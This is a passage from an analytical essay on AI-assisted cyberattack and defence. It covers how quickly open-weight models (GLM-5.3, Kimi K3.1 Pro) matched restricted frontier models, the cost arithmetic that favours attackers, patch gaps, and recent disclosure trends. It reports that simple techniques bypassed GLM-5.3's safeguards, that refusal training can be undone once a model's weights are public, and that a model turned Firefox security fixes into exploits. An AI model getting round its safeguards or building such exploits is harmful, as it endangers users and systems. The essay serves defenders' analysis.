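The model seems to matter more for long attacks. AISI used the same fairly simple harness for every model on its 32-step network, and only the newest ones finished. Fort also accepts that building complicated exploits may depend more on frontier models. Mythos had found an unusual way to fit a long FreeBSD attack into limited space. None of the small models in Fort's test proposed it, though some suggested alternatives that nobody has tried. So a harness may let a defender find most of the weak steps with an ordinary model, while an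 attacker still needs a strong model to link them.

### How soon attackers get the strong models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, hoping to give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much this head start is worth depends on how long it lasts.

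In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That comparison used closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in April. Kimi K3 had not matched it. In the joint British and American assessment that NIST published, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target in 41 attempts, while the most capable models did so in about 20 of 41.

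The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues judged that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with commercial reasons to emphasise the danger of freely available models, but other tests support their judgement. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

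AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has the latest measurement, from 8 December. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose weights came out in November, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Martin reports that Kimi completed the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do. Neither completed the hardest, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have.

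The test produced too few successes to show which of the two models is better, but it does mean that a company can no longer assume that only Anthropic's approved customers have a model this good at attacking networks. The test networks had no active defenders, and AISI says the results don't necessarily mean that either model could break into a well-defended network.

Safeguards make little difference once a model's weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse more firmly, someone with the weights can often undo that training.

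AISI thinks the gap of four to seven months has broadly held. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in May that it was no longer safe to assume a lag of many months, because researchers had already reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open models. If the agency meant tests like Fort's, its warning was somewhat premature, because the models in those tests had been given the relevant code. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since made the warning much more reasonable.

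### One way in, or every way in

Aldasoro and colleagues think that costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Cheaper searching could therefore help attackers more, even if both sides adopt the same tools at the same pace. Attacks also suit models because each step quickly shows whether it worked. Aldasoro and colleagues note that defenders can use the same feedback to find and fix weaknesses.

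Attackers also benefit from scale. Ignoring the attacker's own time and the risk of arrest, an attempt pays if:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

If each attempt costs $85 and one in a hundred succeeds, the attacker needs to gain more than $8,500 from each success to make a profit. If each attempt costs $42, the attacker needs more than $4,200. The invoicing firm might never have interested a skilled criminal with a week to work on it, but it may interest someone who can attack a thousand small firms overnight. The attacker also doesn't need anyone's approval to start and won't mind if an attempt breaks something.

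This comparison leaves out some of the firm's advantages. The firm can read its own source code and permission policies, and ask the engineer who wrote them what they are for. An outsider has to infer the design from the API's responses, and every request can be logged. The firm can also change the system, and removing one permission can block even attack paths that nobody has found.

This advantage is much smaller for open-source software, where attackers can run the same search on the same code. Who wins then depends partly on whether models make the same mistakes. Suppose an application has ten flaws, and a model finds four of them, which the owner repairs. If an attacker's model has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each of the other six, the chance that it finds at least one is:

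1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

If the attacker's model can find only the same four flaws, it finds nothing once they are fixed. On the application that Semgrep found most difficult, different models found many of the same flaws, so the result was closer to this second case. An owner who searches first with the best model that attackers are likely to have can fix much of what they would find. This protection lasts until somebody uses a better model or harness, so owners have good reason to search again when one appears.

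When one company fixes a flaw in shared software, other users benefit without paying. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may therefore spend too little on finding and disclosing such flaws, and they recommend coordinated scanning. The invoicing firm would benefit if a bank searched a library they both use, but nobody else will search the firm's own software for the missing ownership check.

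### Repairs that take a day and repairs that take a year

Finding a flaw early helps only if the repair arrives before the attacker does. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each week of discovering a particular flaw. If the repair takes one week, the chance that they find it in that time is 5 per cent. If it takes 26 weeks, the chance is:

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74, or 74 per cent

The largest design flaws are slow to fix. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by adding one check, and the developer can send the new version to every customer. Splitting the firm's shared database means changing every function that uses it, finding out which old jobs break, and moving data while customers are still working. No supplier can do this for the firm by sending a patch. If the firm learned about the problem from a restricted model, it could easily be only halfway through the work when an open-weight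 model caught up.

Other design flaws, including those in the firm's invoice route and export role, are quicker to fix than many bugs. Fixing these first gives the firm time to make the larger changes.

None of the studies or official advice discussed here measures how long organisations typically take to fix access-control or permission flaws, but individual cases suggest that noticing a flaw can take much longer than fixing it. OpenEMR's developers took a day to correct their permission check after a user complained, while InLong's unprotected deletion function went unnoticed for years. Models could help organisations notice such flaws much sooner, even if they don't speed up a redesign.

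Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. The model used the security fixes among those changes to find flaws still present in the released version, then built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, says this worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of computing.

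The weakness here is the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and reaching users' computers. An open-source business application could have the same weakness, since a new ownership check in the public code shows everyone which route lacked one. The invoicing firm doesn't have this problem with its own code because it runs the only copy, keeps the source private, and protects every customer as soon as it updates the server.

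### What has happened so far

People are finding and fixing many more flaws, which is the clearest effect so far. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, and Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Critical vulnerabilities published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. These counts also depend on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws, and a higher count may mean that defenders are doing well.

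By late October, the wave of critical disclosures was being called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, an AI researcher, reconsidered his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open model from the start. He still expected faster growth in incidents, not a sudden collapse, and thought open models helped to keep attack and defence in balance. But he said he was nervous about this and that he isn't a security expert.

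Hugging Face is an example of AI helping defenders. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

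Official bodies mostly avoid predicting whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) said that AI lowers barriers for attackers and offers powerful tools for defence, as iTnews reports in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's harness update, defenders have the advantage only if they adopt the tools at least as quickly as attackers do and have enough people to verify and fix what the tools find.

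By that standard, a software company with its own security team is probably better off than it was a year ago, and a hospital that runs twenty old systems and can't make its suppliers fix them faster is probably worse off. The hospital can search each system for flaws for $44, but it can't change the systems itself. It can still limit what each one is able to reach, without the supplier's permission or a frontier model.
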